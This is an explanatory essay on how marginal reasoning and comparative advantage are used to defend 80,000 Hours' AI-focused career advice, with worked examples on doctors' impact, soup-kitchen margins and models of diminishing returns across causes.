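# Marginal reasoning and comparative advantage as defences of AI-focused career advice

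## The advice, the objection and the two replies

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit named after the rough number of hours in a career. It tells readers to choose a cause (a problem such as malaria, factory farming or climate change) carefully, because it thinks extra work on the most pressing causes can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on familiar ones such as education in rich countries. For about a decade it has put the dangers of advanced AI at the top of its list.

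Critics object that a whole community should not crowd into one cause. Defenders of the advice have two replies, both borrowed from economics. The first, based on marginal reasoning, is that the advice concerns what the next person should do, not how everyone should be distributed. The second, based on the theory of comparative advantage, is that people sort themselves by what they are relatively good at, so some go into AI and others work elsewhere.

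### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. For the next nine years it also kept producing new research on other causes, such as global health and nuclear war. In March 2025 it announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it would instead put its proactive effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do for pay.

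80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing more on AGI. First, its staff now found AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the version for its own website, uses the looser phrase "within the next decade". Second, governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around AI, so people could still influence them. Third, 80,000 Hours believed it could help more people do so if it narrowed its focus, because it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well.

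80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in causes unrelated to AI, and it accepted that those areas would become more neglected as a result. It kept old articles online and continued to list other roles on its job board, but with a higher bar for including them. It described the change as a bet that might not succeed, and referred readers with other priorities to other advisers. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that in June 2025 the organisation also merged the separate categories on its list of problems into a more unified ranking.

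The current position dates from May 2026. 80,000 Hours (2026) says it focuses on "existential-scale" issues from advanced AI, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently take away its ability to shape its future. It names AI systems that seek power against human wishes, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It considers these the most pressing problems in the world "by a considerable margin". The organisation also describes itself as cause-neutral, saying its staff would change the strategy if they stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

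Many people hear this advice. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports 50 staff, a plan for roughly 300 advising calls in the following quarter, and about 181 newly discovered cases of someone getting a position through its job board. A video on one AI failure had drawn over three million views. The update also announced a new edition of the career guide from Penguin Random House, with an added chapter on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

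80,000 Hours does not advise every reader to work on AI. Even in its March 2025 announcement, which made the strongest case for the shift, it denied that AI was the right field for "everyone trying to maximise the impact of their career". On its ranking page, it says it hopes to help a majority of the people who engage with its advice aim for one of the problems on its main list. AI dominates the top of that list, but the list still includes factory farming, preventable disease in poor countries and climate change. In late November 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours called a full-time switch to AI "fantastic" for those who can make it, but he granted that most people can't and offered them other ways to help (Wiblin 2026, *Feel powerless about AI risk?*).

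### What one more person adds

A few terms from economics are central to the dispute, and the example of a soup kitchen is enough to explain them. Suppose the kitchen opens on Saturday mornings, and the number of meals it serves depends on how many volunteers come.

| Volunteers in the kitchen | Total meals | Average per volunteer | Meals the last arrival adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
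| 2 | 70 | 35 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 105 | 21 | 5 |

The *total value* of the volunteers' work is the number of meals they produce together, and the *average value* is that number divided by the number of volunteers. The *margin* is the next unit of a resource, here the next volunteer, given what everyone else is already doing. *Marginal value* is what that volunteer adds. In the last column, each additional volunteer adds less than the one before because the first arrivals take the most useful jobs and later ones get in each other's way. Economists call this *diminishing returns*.

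If there is also a van, one driver could take 15 ready-made meals to housebound neighbours who would otherwise go without, and a second driver would add nothing. A new volunteer should cook if two people are already in the kitchen, because a third cook adds 20 meals, but should drive if there are already four, because a fifth cook adds only 5. Comparing the van's 15 meals with the four cooks' average of 25 each would mislead the volunteer, because the average doesn't measure what a fifth cook would add.

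So far every volunteer is equally good at everything. In reality, people differ in *personal fit*, which 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* defines as how productive someone would be in a job over the long term, relative to the average of the other people likely to take it. If coordination plays no part, the good a person does in a role is roughly the role's marginal value multiplied by their personal fit. A fifth volunteer who cooks twice as productively as the usual helper adds 10 meals instead of 5 and should still drive, but one who cooks four times as productively adds 20 and should cook.

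Careers are harder to measure, but the same reasoning applies. 80,000 Hours scores a problem by its scale, its neglectedness and how far extra work can solve it. Neglectedness stands in for the position on the table, because a problem with few people working on it usually still has good openings. The same pattern holds for money. *Doing good together*, an 80,000 Hours article on coordination, gives the example of research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), where the first $10 million probably achieves more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million.

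### The objection

Some critics dispute the ranking itself. They doubt that AGI is near, that it is dangerous, or that anyone knows how to make it safer. 80,000 Hours agrees that the ranking depends heavily on such views. Without the organisation's beliefs about AGI, its focus on catastrophe and the weight it gives to future generations, AI would stand out less on the list, and factory farming and global health would move up.

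The objection considered here does not depend on those doubts. A critic can accept that AI may well be the most pressing problem, and that each person who received the advice was advised well, and still object to the combined effect. Advice that many people follow shapes a community's *total allocation*, meaning how its people are distributed across causes, and that allocation can be bad even if each recommendation looked right when the adviser made it.

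The soup kitchen shows how this could happen. Before anyone arrives, the organiser messages five volunteers at home to say that one more person would do the most good in the kitchen. This is true while the kitchen is empty, since the first cook produces 40 meals and a driver 15. But all five volunteers go to the kitchen and produce 105 meals, when four cooks and a driver would have produced 115.

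A commenter named Rocky raised a version of the worry directly under 80,000 Hours' March 2025 announcement, accepting that the new direction had value but wanting a career service for many causes to survive alongside it. Rocky argued that smaller and newer projects could not soon fill the gap, and that promising people would find it harder to reach work outside AI. Rocky also argued from the organisation's own assumptions that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they accept that forecast. It would also still need people who reduce suffering in the meantime, Rocky added.

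80,000 Hours raises much of the same concern in its own writing on coordination. It warns against *single-player thinking*, in which a person picks the best action on the assumption that nobody else will change what they do in response. Someone who thinks this way will want to put everything into whichever area looks best. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that even a community that agreed completely about its priorities should have about 40% of its people in the most effective area, though this figure could easily be too high or too low by ten percentage points or more.

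### First reply: the advice is for the next person

The first reply is that the advice addresses where one more person should go, given where everyone is today. The version below combines statements from the ranking page of 80,000 Hours.

1. The ranking identifies the problems where "an additional person can have the greatest social impact", given how society already allocates its effort.
2. Fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks from AI, which is very few for a problem of such importance, so an additional person can do more good there than in most other causes.
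3. What most of the world does "will remain unaffected by what we say", so the adviser can take the present allocation as given.
4. Conclusion: the next person with good enough personal fit should go into *AI risk work*, meaning technical, policy, operational or other work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.
5. A recommendation to the next person is not a recommendation about how everyone should be distributed. "If everyone followed our advice, our list would need to be totally different".
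6. Conclusion: the advice does not imply that everyone should work on AI, and an objection to everyone working on AI is not an objection to the advice.

Alongside the third premise, 80,000 Hours promises to change its advice if the world does begin to respond to what it says. The fifth premise follows from the method, since a problem gets onto the list partly because few people work on it and would move down if many more people did.

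A staff member used the same form of argument in answering Rocky. They said that work to reduce existing suffering remains "incredibly valuable" and that the new strategy does not change that. The strategy means only that 80,000 Hours thinks "our next marginal efforts are best focused on the risks arising from AI". Those efforts were the organisation's own staff time, website and connections. The marginal reply therefore covers both where a reader should work and how an advice organisation should spend its next hour.

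### Second reply: people sort themselves

The second reply addresses how the community as a whole will end up distributed if thousands of people hear the same ranking, a question the first reply leaves open. Its premises come from the ranking page and the two articles on coordination.

1. People differ greatly in what they would be good at. According to 80,000 Hours, a person may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits better, which can make a less pressing problem the better choice.
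2. Returns diminish. A group that is large compared with a problem's capacity to absorb people starts to run out of fruitful things to do there.
3. Conclusion: even a community that agrees AI comes first does the most good if its members follow their comparative advantage (roughly, the work in which each gives up least of the alternative), which puts some in AI and others elsewhere.
4. Members notice what others are doing and adjust. 80,000 Hours judges the effective altruism community "at least somewhat responsive": word eventually gets out about which roles most need people, and some are willing to fill the gaps.
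5. Conclusion: those best suited to AI will go into AI, the rest will work on other causes, and the total allocation will come out reasonably well although everyone heard the same advice.

The argument depends on the fourth premise to get from the first conclusion, about how people *should* be distributed, to the second, about how they *will* be. 80,000 Hours asserts that premise mainly about roles within the community, such as research, operations and *earning to give* (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income). Defenders of the AI advice also need it to hold for causes.

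Greg Lewis's choice is a real example of the pattern. He trained as a doctor, studied how much good doctors do, and concluded that he could do more good outside medicine. Someone in that position who thinks AI is the more pressing risk, and who ignores what everyone else is doing, might retrain in machine learning or earn to give. 80,000 Hours suggests asking instead who in the community is relatively best placed to work on pandemics. Few of the community's researchers had medical training or contacts in public health, and partly for that reason Lewis went into research on biological risks.

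## What the next person should do and what everyone should do

Someone can accept that the next person with suitable skills would do the most good in AI and still deny that everyone should work there. The first claim is about adding one person while everyone else's work stays the same, whereas the second is about changing everyone's work.

A little notation shows how far apart the claims are. Assume for simplicity that everyone is equally suited to every job and that returns diminish everywhere. Let a(n) be the good that the nth person in AI adds, and b(n) the good that the nth person in all other work adds. If j people already work on AI and k people work elsewhere, the claim about the next person is:

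a(j + 1) > b(k + 1)

The claim about everyone is that a population of N people does the most good with all N of them in AI. That is true only if:

a(N) ≥ b(1)

The last person to enter AI, when the field is as crowded as it can be, must add at least as much as the first person to do anything else. This condition is far more demanding. With five volunteers, the soup kitchen fails it, because a fifth cook adds less than a first driver.

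But "everyone" can mean every worker in the world or everyone who listens to a particular adviser. If the listeners are few compared with the number of people the cause can absorb, each arrival hardly reduces the value of the next, and it could be right for every suitable listener to go into AI. So the difference between what the next person should do and what everyone should do is enormous for the whole world but may be negligible for a student club. The effective altruism community is somewhere in between, which is why the size of the group advised matters so much to the dispute.

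### "What if everyone did that?"

80,000 Hours first used the marginal reply to defend earning to give, the advice people associated with the organisation in its early years. People often asked what would happen if everyone did it. In 80,000 Hours' *Universalisability* (2012), Seb Farquhar describes the usual objection that if everybody left their jobs for high-earning careers in order to donate, "there wouldn't be anybody to give the money to!"

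Farquhar's main answer was that the advice depended on the state of the world. 80,000 Hours suggested earning to give to some people because, as things stood, it seemed to make a positive difference. If lots of people began doing it anyway, 80,000 Hours would "recommend something else".

He also criticized the test itself because its result depends on how one describes the act. "Earn to give" fails because it would be bad if everyone did it. "Be an effective altruist" does much better, since some effective altruists would earn to give and others would do something else. The test also rules out harmless acts. It would be bad if everyone gave Sally a lollipop, but that is no reason for one person not to give her one.

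Moral philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, a recent philosophy paper, separates two principles that are easy to run together:

- *Generalisation*, which the philosopher Marcus Singer defended, holds that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it.
- *Universalisability*, in R. M. Hare's sense, holds that what is right for one person is right for any similar person in similar circumstances.

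The marginal reply rejects generalisation but is compatible with universalisability, because the number of people already working in a field is one of the circumstances of each case. An adviser can therefore advise the first applicant to go into AI and the hundred-thousandth to do something else without treating similar cases differently.

Generalisation also gives the wrong answer in some ordinary cases. It is fine to sit in a canoe that would sink if everyone sat in it. The entry on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that humanity would die out if nobody had children, but that doesn't make it wrong for a particular person to have none. The entry suggests a better question: "What would happen if everybody were permitted to do that?" Humanity would survive, because enough people want children.

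For careers, the equivalent question is what would happen if everybody felt free to go into AI. That depends on how many people would want to and could, and on whether enough of the others would choose different work. The second reply, about comparative advantage, is supposed to answer this. So a defender who uses the encyclopedia's question to support the first reply also needs part of the second, even though defenders usually present the two separately.

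Farquhar's point about descriptions is limited too, because "do what the evidence favours" is a safe rule for everyone only if people's evidence is up to date. If the soup-kitchen volunteers choose one at a time, each looking at who is already there, they will divide themselves well between the kitchen and the van, but if they all check at the same moment, they will all choose to cook. The broader description shows that the rule isn't absurd, but not that a community following it will spread out sensibly.

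A thought experiment from the Effective Altruism Forum takes Farquhar's main answer to its logical end by supposing a world government that runs on effective altruist principles and has its own version of 80,000 Hours. This government would long ago have given AI safety and the movement's other current priorities all the people they could use. Its careers advisers would then tell some people to become postal workers, because the postal service would be relatively neglected and one more postal worker could do more good than one more safety researcher. They would send others to work on problems that are serious today but not quite urgent enough to be top priorities.

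One Forum reader objected that no government should plan individual careers, given how badly command economies have done. The proposer accepted this, and another reader noted that wages could allocate people to careers if they tracked the value of people's work. Neither comment affects the main point.

The thought experiment is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ranking AI first means nobody should deliver the post. It is a much weaker reply to a critic of the effective altruism community, which is so small that all its members could move into AI and the world would still have enough postal workers. The critic's concern is the other causes the community supports, some of which have few other supporters.

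### One more doctor

The clearest worked example of the difference between marginal and average value is Greg Lewis's estimate of how much good a doctor does. *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis, 2015) reproduces a series that 80,000 Hours first published in 2012. Lewis first calculated the average, using work by the researcher John Bunker to estimate that medicine gives each person in the UK about seven extra years of healthy life. He multiplied this by 62.6 million people and divided by about 172,000 doctors to get roughly 2,600 healthy years per doctor, or about 90 lives.

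But an extra doctor does not add the average amount. A health service tries to do its most valuable work first, so an extra doctor mostly makes room for less valuable work. Lewis estimated the marginal figure in three ways:

- A curve fitted to life expectancy and doctor numbers across countries gave 950 healthy years per career.
- A regression on richer countries, which also took account of income and health spending, gave about 670, although the effect of doctors was not statistically significant.
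- World Health Organization data on illness and early death gave 645.

He settled on about 760 healthy years, or 25 lives.

There was one more correction. A person who enters medicine partly takes a place that someone else would have filled. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who wrote this part of the series, estimated that each extra person willing to be a doctor raises the number of doctors by only 0.6. He then added 0.2 because an average recruit would tend to displace weaker ones. Multiplying 760 by 0.8 gives about 600 healthy years, or 20 lives. (Todd's 0.6 looks like a slip. He assumes elasticities, meaning sensitivities to pay, of 0.5 for employers' demand and 0.75 for the supply of doctors, and the standard formula then gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. That would bring the final answer down to about 17 lives.)

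Economists and effective altruists call this last effect *replaceability*. William MacAskill (2013) gives a simpler case in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Sophie could save ten lives a week in a charity job, but the next-best applicant would save nine, so she would save only one more life a week by taking it. MacAskill argues that she is much harder to replace as a donor, because if she turned down a lucrative job, whoever took it would probably give little away. This argument also holds the present distribution fixed. If most people in lucrative jobs were already earning to give, Sophie would be replaceable as a donor too.

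Lewis later revised his estimate downwards. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* puts the average at about 2,100 DALYs averted per career. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Counting 30 of them as one life gives 70 lives. For the marginal figure, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* fits a curve to international data:

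DALYs = 500,000 / (8.96 + doctors) + 25,060

Both quantities are per 100,000 people. (The article prints 50,000 at the start of the formula, but only 500,000 reproduces its results.) The UK has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people. Adding one more doctor lowers the annual burden from 26,678 DALYs to 26,673. That is about five DALYs a year, or 200 over a 40-year career, which is equivalent to about seven lives.

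Even that estimate is probably too high. Rich countries have more doctors, but they also have better health for other reasons. When Lewis controlled for factors such as wealth and education, the estimate fell by half and was not statistically significant. After he also shared the credit with nurses and other staff and allowed for competition for medical school places, his estimate was one or two lives.

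| | 2012 series | Updated series |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 2,600 healthy years (90 lives) | 2,100 healthy years (70 lives) |
| One more doctor | 760 healthy years (25 lives) | 200 healthy years (7 lives) |
| One more doctor, after further corrections | 600 healthy years (20 lives) | About 40 healthy years (1 or 2 lives) |

These numbers are rough, and the large drop between the two versions is a reason not to rely on any of them. The gap between the first two rows is more robust. When Lewis left clinical practice, there was no "Greg-shaped hole" in the health service, because his colleagues took over his most important tasks and dropped their least important ones. If every doctor in the UK left, no colleagues would remain to do this, and the loss per doctor would be much closer to the average. So "the next altruist should not become a doctor" does not imply that nobody should be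 a doctor. For the same reason, "the next person should work on AI" does not imply that everyone should.

Lewis acknowledges in a footnote that his argument assumes the rest of the world stays as it is. If everyone who wanted to be a doctor in the UK read his articles and chose something else, he writes, an additional doctor would eventually do a lot more good. On his curve, before any correction for wealth and education, one more doctor would avert five DALYs a year with 300 doctors per 100,000 people, about 42 with 100, and about 141 with 50. Advice against medicine would therefore go out of date if enough people followed it, and so would advice in favour of AI.

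### Four things a critic may mean

People who object that 80,000 Hours sends everyone into AI may have any of four complaints in mind:

1. The advice tells everyone to work on AI.
2. The advice moves too many people into AI at once.
3. One more person in AI adds less than 80,000 Hours claims.
4. Choices that are each best for the person making them can add up to a bad result.

Only the first confuses marginal with total allocation.

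That confusion has a long history. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) recalls that when effective altruism was new and Piper was a student, the most common response to its advice was "Well, if everyone did that, it'd go really badly." Piper would reply that the student group had five people and that a few hundred people worldwide had pledged to donate. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* still has to correct readers who think earning to give is the organisation's top recommendation for most people.

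Advice about AI has been read the same way. Years before the 2025 shift, a critic on the Forum took 80,000 Hours' main article to mean that the movement should focus on AI alone, and asked whether it was responsible to recommend that to everyone. 80,000 Hours answered that only two of its nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety, and that fit and coordination could make other problems a better choice. The point about career paths would be harder to make now that the organisation puts its proactive effort into AI, but the point about fit and coordination still holds.

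Some supporters come close to telling everyone in a particular group to work on AI. *Longtermists should work on AI* addresses people who give great weight to the distant future. It allows that some of them may have skills better suited to other work, but expects this to be "pretty rare", since AI safety and governance need such a wide range of skills. A critic who takes this to mean that nearly all longtermists should work on AI has read it correctly. The argument isn't necessarily wrong, because longtermists are a small group and AI might absorb most of them before returns fell very far. But a defender can't dismiss the critic by saying that the advice was meant only for the next person.

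The complaint that too many people are moving is about the size and speed of a change, and Piper now holds a version of it. Piper says the student reply was right in a sense, since the best charities still need money, but concludes, "I think I was deeply wrong." Effective altruism is still tiny compared with all philanthropy, but it has become a large presence in neglected fields such as AI safety and farmed-animal welfare, where a sudden influx of money can change how the whole field works. "It's no longer sufficient to give advice that's good on the margin," Piper writes. Piper understands marginal reasoning but thinks the movement has grown too large to assume that its own choices leave the margin unchanged.

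*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a Forum post, describes a growing sense that for many prominent organisations "making AGI go well is functionally all that matters". Here too the objection is to the movement as a whole, which the author thinks is going down this path "too hard". The author grants that not everyone who rebrands themselves around AI safety is making a mistake.

A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. The commenter worried that AI safety would otherwise end up "taking over the broader EA ecosystem in a way that cannot be reversed". The same worry applies to Farquhar's promise to recommend something else if the world changes. That promise is useful only if somebody notices the change and the people who have moved can move back.

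One critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good. That is a fair defence of having a focus, but an organisation that has mostly stopped investigating other careers will find it harder to tell when one of them has become the better choice for the next person.

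Someone who says that one more person in AI adds less than 80,000 Hours claims is using marginal reasoning correctly and disputing the numbers. Lewis made the same kind of argument about medicine. Under Elmore's Forum post, which the next subsection covers, a commenter called yz complained that some people treat "marginal" as a "sentiment" about which causes deserve attention, instead of measuring what resources a field has and lacks. A critic could accept every premise about the importance of AI and still find that the field has plenty of applicants and too few managers to supervise them. Answering that critic requires evidence about the current state of the field.

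The complaint about choices adding up badly appeared in 2012, when the socialist Pete Mills debated Todd and Farquhar in the *Oxford Left Review*. In *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, an online discussion of the exchange, a commenter reconstructed Mills's case without endorsing it. On this reconstruction, advice that is right for an individual can be "irresponsible when directed at the aggregate". One vote almost never decides an election, so it may be sound to tell a busy friend not to bother, but a statewide campaign with the same message would be a bad idea. Similarly, losing one activist barely affects the chances of political reform, but advice that steers many promising activists into well-paid jobs could ruin those chances.

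Two replies in that discussion used marginal reasoning to defend the advice. One said that 80,000 Hours would presumably change its advice once it could influence a significant fraction of the workers in some sector. The other compared 80,000 Hours to a travel adviser who recommends a remote place because few tourists go there. That is good advice for one client, but the commenter admitted that "To enough people it is bad advice".

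The first of those replies is reasonable if returns diminish smoothly, because an adviser who keeps checking will see the value of the next person fall. The activism case is harder because a campaign may need some minimum number of committed people. Each departure can then look harmless until the campaign collapses, so the adviser gets little warning. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* gives a different reason to take the worry seriously. It proposes a theory on which people who decide by similar reasoning should take that similarity into account, and this might apply to thousands of readers working from one ranking. Such coordination failures can happen even if everyone understands what "marginal" means.

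### When supporters misuse "marginal"

Supporters of the advice can also get the concept wrong. In *EAs forgot what "marginal" means*, Holly Elmore (2025) accused effective altruists of misusing it in several ways. Elmore advocates pausing AI development, and many of the examples come from arguments about how to make AI safer, but the criticisms apply equally to career advice.

The most direct charge is that people say "marginal" when they mean "the absolute best action for anyone to do". Elmore's example is the advice to keep quiet about AI safety while rising through government. It may have been plausible for one more person six years earlier, when the public knew little about AI safety, but people kept repeating it as if it were always correct, even though public familiarity had grown a great deal. Another commenter, NickLaing, agreed and added that general advice tends to underrate people's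 backgrounds and abilities, which can change the best option by orders of magnitude.

Elmore also objected to people who treat a particular future as inevitable and then work out the best next step from there. Elmore considered this speculation, which is legitimate but should not be called marginal thinking. Finally, Elmore complained that people equate working at the margin with looking for extremely high leverage, such as a small chance of a technical breakthrough, and look down on the slow democratic work of changing people's minds.

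Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that the disagreement seemed to be less about the word "marginal" than about how actions lead to good outcomes and what their expected value is (the average of the possible results, weighted by probability). Elmore insisted that it was "literally about what the word marginal means", and that people were using the word to "sneak in" assumptions about what is effective. Nanda asked whether Elmore would be happy if people made all the same claims without the word. Elmore said yes, because the trade-offs would then be explicit.

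Each of them seems partly right. Nanda's diagnosis fits the complaint about leverage. Someone who prefers a long shot at a technical breakthrough to a petition drive may have estimated expected value poorly while using "marginal" correctly. The diagnosis doesn't fit the charge about "best for anyone", because that phrase reflects a plain conceptual mistake. Supporters who use it are making the same mistake as a critic who hears "everyone should work on AI", except that they approve of the conclusion.

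The dispute over inevitable futures is less clear-cut. A student who starts a degree today may not reach AI risk work for several years, so an adviser has to speculate about what one more person will add by then. Elmore's criticism applies when the adviser presents that forecast as a fact about the present.

Relying on an outdated count of the people already in the field is probably the most serious problem for defenders of the AI advice, because the error is easy to miss. Someone repeating six-year-old advice may still say "the next person" and have the logic right, with only the count wrong.

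## When the same advice reaches many people

Career advice goes out of date if enough people follow it, as Lewis's figures for doctors showed. How soon that happens depends on how many people move, how large the causes are and how quickly returns diminish.

### A model with two causes

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI and 1,000 work on all the other causes a community supports. Let A be the number in AI and B the number elsewhere, and let the total value of their work be:

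total value = a ln(A) + b ln(B)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps rising but more and more slowly. The weights a and b for the two causes are fixed, unlike the functions a(n) and b(n) used earlier. One more person adds about a/A in AI and about b/B elsewhere.

With a = 3 and b = 1, the next person initially adds 0.003 in AI, three times the 0.001 they would add elsewhere. The table shows what happens as people leave the other causes for AI. The units are arbitrary, but for scale, doubling the number of people in the other causes would add 0.69.

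| People who move | In AI | In other causes | One more in AI adds | One more elsewhere adds | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 900 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | +0.18 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | +0.52 |
| 839 | 1,839 | 161 | 0.0016 | 0.0062 | about 0 |
| 900 | 1,900 | 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0100 | −0.38 |

Each of the first 500 moves raises the total. With 1,500 people in AI and 500 elsewhere, the two margins are equal, so the community can't gain by moving anyone either way. Every later move lowers the total. After about 839 moves the whole gain is gone, and after 900 the community is worse off than if nobody had moved.

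In every row, "the next person should go into AI" was true for the first person to move, but it is a mistake to extrapolate from that person to all 900. The first move gains the community about 0.002. Multiplying that by 900 gives a gain of 1.8, whereas the model gives a loss of 0.38.

Grantmakers use the same rule of equal margins. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes it as one of two main frameworks behind the global health and wellbeing grants of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

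The model's results depend heavily on AI's initial advantage, which is an invented figure, and on the size of the causes. If an AI worker initially added ten times as much as a worker elsewhere, the best split would be 1,818 people in AI and 182 elsewhere, so 818 people should move. With 100,000 people in each cause, an AI worker would still add 2.95 times as much as a worker elsewhere after 900 moves, so advice that was right for the first person would be right for all 900. 80,000 Hours likewise suspects that diminishing returns are small at the margin in large populations.

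### How quickly returns diminish

The logarithm has some theoretical support. Suppose a research field has ten problems that take about one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first 10 person-years solve ten problems, the next 100 solve ten more, and the next 1,000 another ten. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort brings the same benefit, so the benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of effort.

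Cotton-Barratt, who has written a series on prioritising research, shows that this pattern follows from three assumptions. The problems' difficulties must be spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems must not be systematically more or less valuable, and no single discovery can be far more valuable than the rest. The last assumption may fail for AI safety, where one breakthrough could matter more than everything else. But he argues that even for a single problem of unknown difficulty, the *expected* benefit often grows roughly logarithmically.

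The result also doesn't depend much on the order in which people tackle the problems. When researchers work on everything in parallel, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, doubling the effort cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. The approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning or end of a field, which is a reason for caution in applying it to one as young as AI safety. Cotton-Barratt's companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), reports supporting data from drug approvals, the history of research and other areas.

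This theory is about all the effort a field has ever received, whereas the two-cause model counts the people working now. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research productivity, describes a model that separates the two effects. One parameter measures how much harder ideas become to find as a technology advances, and another measures how much extra progress comes from more effort at a given moment. A large influx of people could reduce the value of the next person in both ways, by crowding the field today and by using up the easier problems sooner.

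A more general formula lets returns fall faster or more slowly. It makes the value of one more person in a cause with n people proportional to 1/n^η, where η (eta) sets the rate of decline. This is called an isoelastic function, and η = 1 gives the logarithmic case. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, derives the formula by assuming that the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows a power law, with a few excellent ones and many poor ones, and that people take the best first.

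The two-cause example, again starting with 1,000 people in each cause and a threefold advantage for AI, comes out very differently as η changes:

| η | Effect of doubling a cause on the value of one more person | Best number to move | Result of moving 500 | Result of moving 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Falls by 23% | 899 | Gain | Almost the largest possible gain |
| 1 | Falls by 50% | 500 | Largest possible gain | Loss |
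| 2 | Falls by 75% | 268 | No net change | Severe loss |

So 900 moves can be a serious mistake or almost exactly right, even though the first person faces the same threefold advantage in both cases. The value 0.375 is an actual estimate that, according to the same post, Open Philanthropy used in 2021 to model donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy has also said that it thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

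The logarithmic model probably exaggerates the damage when everyone leaves a cause. A commenter on the post noted that when η is 1 or more, the formula makes the first person in an empty cause infinitely valuable. Emptying a cause is therefore infinitely bad under the formula. With η = 0.375, the total would be higher than at the start even if all 1,000 people moved into AI.

### Estimates for actual causes

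How fast returns fall depends on what a field is short of. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) illustrates this with two malaria charities. A charity that distributes bednets can use a second $10 million to expand to a place with slightly less malaria, so its cost-effectiveness might fall from 1,100 to 1,000 on Open Philanthropy's scale. The cost-effectiveness of a charity that researches new treatments might fall from 2,000 to 500, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

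AI safety research looks more like the second charity, but extra workers may not lose value the way extra money does. In the example, money loses value because specialists are scarce, and another specialist would relieve the shortage. If managers or funded posts were scarce instead, another applicant would add much less. A broad field also fills more slowly than its parts, since people who can't find useful work in technical research may find it in policy or operations.

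Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to allocate charitable resources, has made the most direct attempts to compare whole causes. Its Portfolio Builder Tool divides a donor's budget between global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Rethink Priorities supplies default, optimistic and pessimistic isoelastic curves for each cause, and users can set their own.

Even with diminishing returns, a donor who simply maximises expected value usually gives most of the budget to existential risk, and often all of it. In one example, the donor was optimistic about global health and animal welfare and pessimistic about the chance that existential-risk projects would succeed, but thought success would be extremely valuable. The allocation tool put the whole budget into existential risk. Adding a little aversion to the risk of achieving nothing moved it all to global health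 and animal welfare. Someone who thinks the stakes in AI are vastly higher can therefore accept diminishing returns and still want a very large share of the community to work on it.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among specialist funds. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a model that allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the marginal value of the fund that received the money falls at a rate specific to that fund, and the next step goes to whichever fund is now best. Giving all $200 million to the fund that was best at the first step would ignore this decline, much like moving 900 people because the first should move.

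The fund's curves are based on the views of its staff, outside experts and fund managers, so they are informed judgements more than measurements. They also describe the value of extra money, which an organisation can spend on whatever it lacks. A new worker brings particular skills, so the curves can't show how quickly the value of each additional worker would fall in AI compared with animal welfare.

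For people, the nearest thing is the rough split behind the 40% figure from 80,000 Hours. The other 60% would go as follows, 80,000 Hours suggests:

- 23% to the one or two next-best areas
- 15% to neglected areas that might become top priorities
- 12% to research on which problems matter most
- 10% to areas with a high chance of success

The split assumes that each area can absorb a similar number of people. It reflects diminishing returns, but also the value of learning about new areas and of building a good reputation.

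### Increasing returns and newcomers

Some activities have increasing returns, at least for a while. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reports, as a preliminary finding, that universities show increasing, constant and decreasing returns in different cases, and that national research and development tends to show increasing returns. If AI risk work also had increasing returns, each person who joined would make the next more valuable, and the adviser could keep recommending it for longer.

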